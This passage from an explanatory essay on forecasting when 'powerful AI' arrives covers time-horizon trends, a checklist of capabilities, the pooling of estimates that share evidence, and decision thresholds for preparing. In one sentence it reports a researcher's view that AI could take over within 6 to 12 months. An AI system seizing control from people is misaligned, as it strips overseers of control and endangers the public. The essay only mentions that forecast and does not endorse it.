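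| Doubling time | Time horizon at the end of 2027 | Date of a 2,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 months (the recent rate, sped up 1.9-fold) | 5,200 hours | October 2027 |
| 3.6 months (the recent rate) | 520 hours | Mid-2028 |
| 7 months (the long-run rate) | 150 hours | Early 2030 |

The time horizon will reach a work year by the end of 2027 only if the doubling time falls below 2.4 months. The speed-up METR estimates at Anthropic would be enough for that if it applied fully to time horizons, but the reported doubling time doesn't yet reflect such a speed-up. If the 40-hour figure were off by as much as ErnestScribbler considered, the dates would move by only about four months at the recent rate and eight months at the long-run rate.

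*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether companies will build their own software instead of buying it, made a similar projection in October. It used METR's older data, which end with a model from April 2026, and a doubling time of 129 days. It projected a time horizon of one work week around December 2026, within weeks of the report about GPT-6 Astra, although METR had changed its tasks in between.

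They also fitted a line only to leading models released before coding agents appeared in February 2025. All eight later models were above that line, typically by a factor of 3.6, so a forecast based on it would have been nearly two doublings too low. When Malo and colleagues require 80% success instead of 50%, however, the forecast date for the work year moves to between January 2030 and August 2032.

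Powerful AI may not need a work-year horizon if Cotra is right that agents could divide long projects among themselves. Forecasters who use such thresholds choose them by judgment. In early 2026 Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary for fully automated coding from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, and he and his colleagues gave this as one reason for forecasting an earlier date. If horizons keep growing at the recent rate, that change alone moves the forecast nearly six months earlier. By August, Lifland and colleagues thought it unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to automated coding.

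A work-year horizon would not be sufficient either. At 50% success, the model would still fail half of the year-long tasks, and nearly all of those tasks are in software. METR's follow-up work found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it, and Naam's comparison suggests a wide gap on real work too.

Turning the trend into a probability requires some guesses. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 25% chance that the doubling time falls below 2.4 months, a 50% chance of powerful AI by the deadline if it does, and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of powerful AI by the deadline is then 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.05, or about 16%.

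### Checking each property of powerful AI

Existing models still fall short of the definition. The most direct recent evidence on autonomy is in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which describes a test of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

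| Property | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel winner in most fields | Partly met: yes in mathematics, but not shown in biology or writing |
| All the interfaces of a remote worker | Partly met: close to students on short computer chores, not shown against specialists |
| Autonomy | Partly met: long, well-specified projects succeed, but Hong found no model at an employee's standard |
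| Control of physical equipment | Not shown: it needs a trial of several days in an unfamiliar laboratory |
| Speed | Partly met: METR finds agents several times faster than people, and the criterion is ten times |
| Millions of copies | Not shown: only the developers know how much computing each copy needs |
| Copies that work together | Partly met: dozens have done so under a human director, not a thousand without one |

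The properties share causes, so success at one is evidence about the others. A better training method could improve expertise, autonomy and teamwork together, and a shortage of chips could hold back both speed and the number of copies. Multiplying the properties' separate probabilities ignores these links. If seven properties each had an illustrative 70% chance of being met by the end of 2027, multiplying would give only an 8% chance of meeting them all, but that calculation assumes the properties are independent.

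Suppose instead that progress in 2027 is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that each property has a 95% chance if progress is fast and a 45% chance if it is slow. Each property's overall chance is still 70%, but the chance of all seven is now half of 0.95^7 plus half of 0.45^7, or 35%, which is more than four times as high as before.

Models could improve greatly at programming and still lack the judgment of a great biologist, so assuming that every capability will arrive at the same time would be the opposite mistake. The chance of meeting all seven criteria can't be higher than the chance of meeting the hardest one.

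It is easier to start with the hardest property and then estimate the chance that a model that met it would also have the other six. Most readers will consider expertise across most fields the hardest. If that has an illustrative 30% chance by the deadline, and the other six properties would accompany it 70% of the time, the overall chance is 21%.

### Combining estimates that share evidence

Forecasts often agree because the forecasters have read the same report. Mowshowitz collected reactions to METR's assessment of Anthropic. Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Lifland and colleagues say the same assessment was the biggest single reason they updated their forecast.

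Suppose a reader starts with a 20% chance of powerful AI by the deadline and thinks METR's findings are twice as likely if powerful AI will arrive by then as if it won't. The odds double from 1:4 to 1:2, and the probability rises to 33%. If the reader doubled the odds again for each of two forecasters who had reacted to the same findings, the probability would reach 67%. Those forecasters may add some insight of their own, but doubling the odds for each of them would count METR's investigation of Anthropic three times.

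Sarma and colleagues treat the general shift towards earlier dates as a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. These methods do differ, but traders on prediction markets also read the models and the test results, so the methods are less independent than they look.

One remedy is to group the estimates by the evidence behind them, average within each group, and then average the group averages. The table shows this calculation for the end of 2027.

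| Main evidence | Estimates | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's odds | 38%, or about 30% with the pace correction | 34% |
| Time-horizon trend | 16% | 16% |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | 35% to 65%, from Lifland and colleagues | 50% |
| Forecasts on Metaculus | 11% | 11% |

The last figure comes from Metaculus's median date of 2032 for general AI and assumes, for illustration, a constant rate of arrival. Weighting the four groups equally, also for illustration, gives an average of 28%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds instead gives 25%, so the choice of formula makes little difference here. How the forecasts are grouped matters more. If three forecasters had each given 50% after reading METR's assessment, counting them separately instead of as one group would raise the average from 28% to 35%.

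Even these groups overlap. METR produced both the time horizons and the assessment, and Amodei runs the company that it assessed.

The estimates are also for different events. Lifland and colleagues' milestone is harder than "most fields" but doesn't require millions of copies, and Metaculus's is probably easier. A figure nearer 20% seems reasonable because the seven criteria are strict and one system has to meet them all. Someone who trusts METR's assessment could defend 40%, and someone who expects judgment to improve slowly could defend 5%. Anyone who goes outside that range would have to argue that most of this evidence is misleading.

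### How far a new statement should move a reader

A lab leader's new statement is evidence only to the extent that it adds to what the leader has already said. Suppose Amodei repeats that powerful AI is one to two years away. For illustration, assume a 95% chance that he would say this if powerful AI were coming by the end of 2027, and a 90% chance if it weren't. A reader who had put the probability of powerful AI by then at 20% would raise it to about 21%.

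An admission that the date had slipped would be much more informative, because it would go against his interests. Suppose, again for illustration, that he would announce a two-year delay 5% of the time if powerful AI was coming by the deadline and 30% of the time if it wasn't. After such an announcement, the reader's estimate of the chance that it arrives by the deadline should fall from 20% to 4%. For the same reason, his statement in February that "We don't have that now" deserved more trust than his forecasts.

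The reasons and data a lab leader gives for a forecast count for more than the leader's confidence. If the leader publishes an unreleased model's results on new tasks, outsiders can check them. But if the leader cites the time-horizon chart, a reader who has already used it would be counting it twice, so only the part of the statement that rests on private information should change the estimate.

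### When being early and being late have different costs

A probability of 20% doesn't by itself tell anyone what to do. Let c be the cost of having prepared if powerful AI does not arrive by the deadline, and b the net benefit of having prepared if it does. Preparing is worthwhile on average when the probability p satisfies

p > c / (c + b)

The costs and benefits in the following table are illustrative, and only their ratio matters.

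| Decision | Cost if powerful AI is late | Benefit if it arrives | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government agency writes an emergency plan | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| A student leaves university to work on AI now | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| A company buys computing power for a country of geniuses | 10 | 1 | 91% |

If the forecast has a 20% chance of being right, the agency should write its plan and the student should stay at university. The company should not make its purchase even if the chance is 50%. Anthropic's caution about buying computing power is therefore weak evidence against Amodei's forecast, and an agency's emergency plan would be equally weak evidence for it.

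Sarma and colleagues point out that a government official and a venture capitalist can accept the same forecast and still act differently, because they give different weight to security risks and the benefits of innovation. The review advises planners to prepare for early arrival as a scenario, as defence planners do for a crisis over Taiwan, without waiting for agreement on its probability. It also warns that a forecast of 20% doesn't show whether a proposed action would change the outcome.

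Many decisions don't have to be all or nothing. According to Sarma and colleagues, policies on jobs can respond to effects that appear in the labour market, while safety and security measures should follow what the models can do. They suggest deciding in advance which events would force planners to reconsider a later date, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or substantially automating more than half of AI research. The share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude led rose to 26% within six months. Anthropic's definition may not match the one in the review, but a planner who uses the second trigger should check it every month, since a yearly check could come too late.

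### A checklist for the next forecast

1. Write down the original words, the definition and the calendar deadline.
2. Convert the forecaster's odds into a chance by that deadline, and try more than one curve.
3. Allow for the time that has passed and for the forecaster's record, and check that the record is recent enough to apply.
4. Extend the best measured trend at a fast rate and a slow one, and work out what rate the claim requires.
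5. Mark each part of the definition as met, partly met or not shown, and begin with the hardest part.
6. Group other people's estimates by their evidence before averaging them.
7. Ask what a new statement adds, and whether the speaker would have made it anyway.
8. Compare the final probability with the one the decision needs, and record what would change it.
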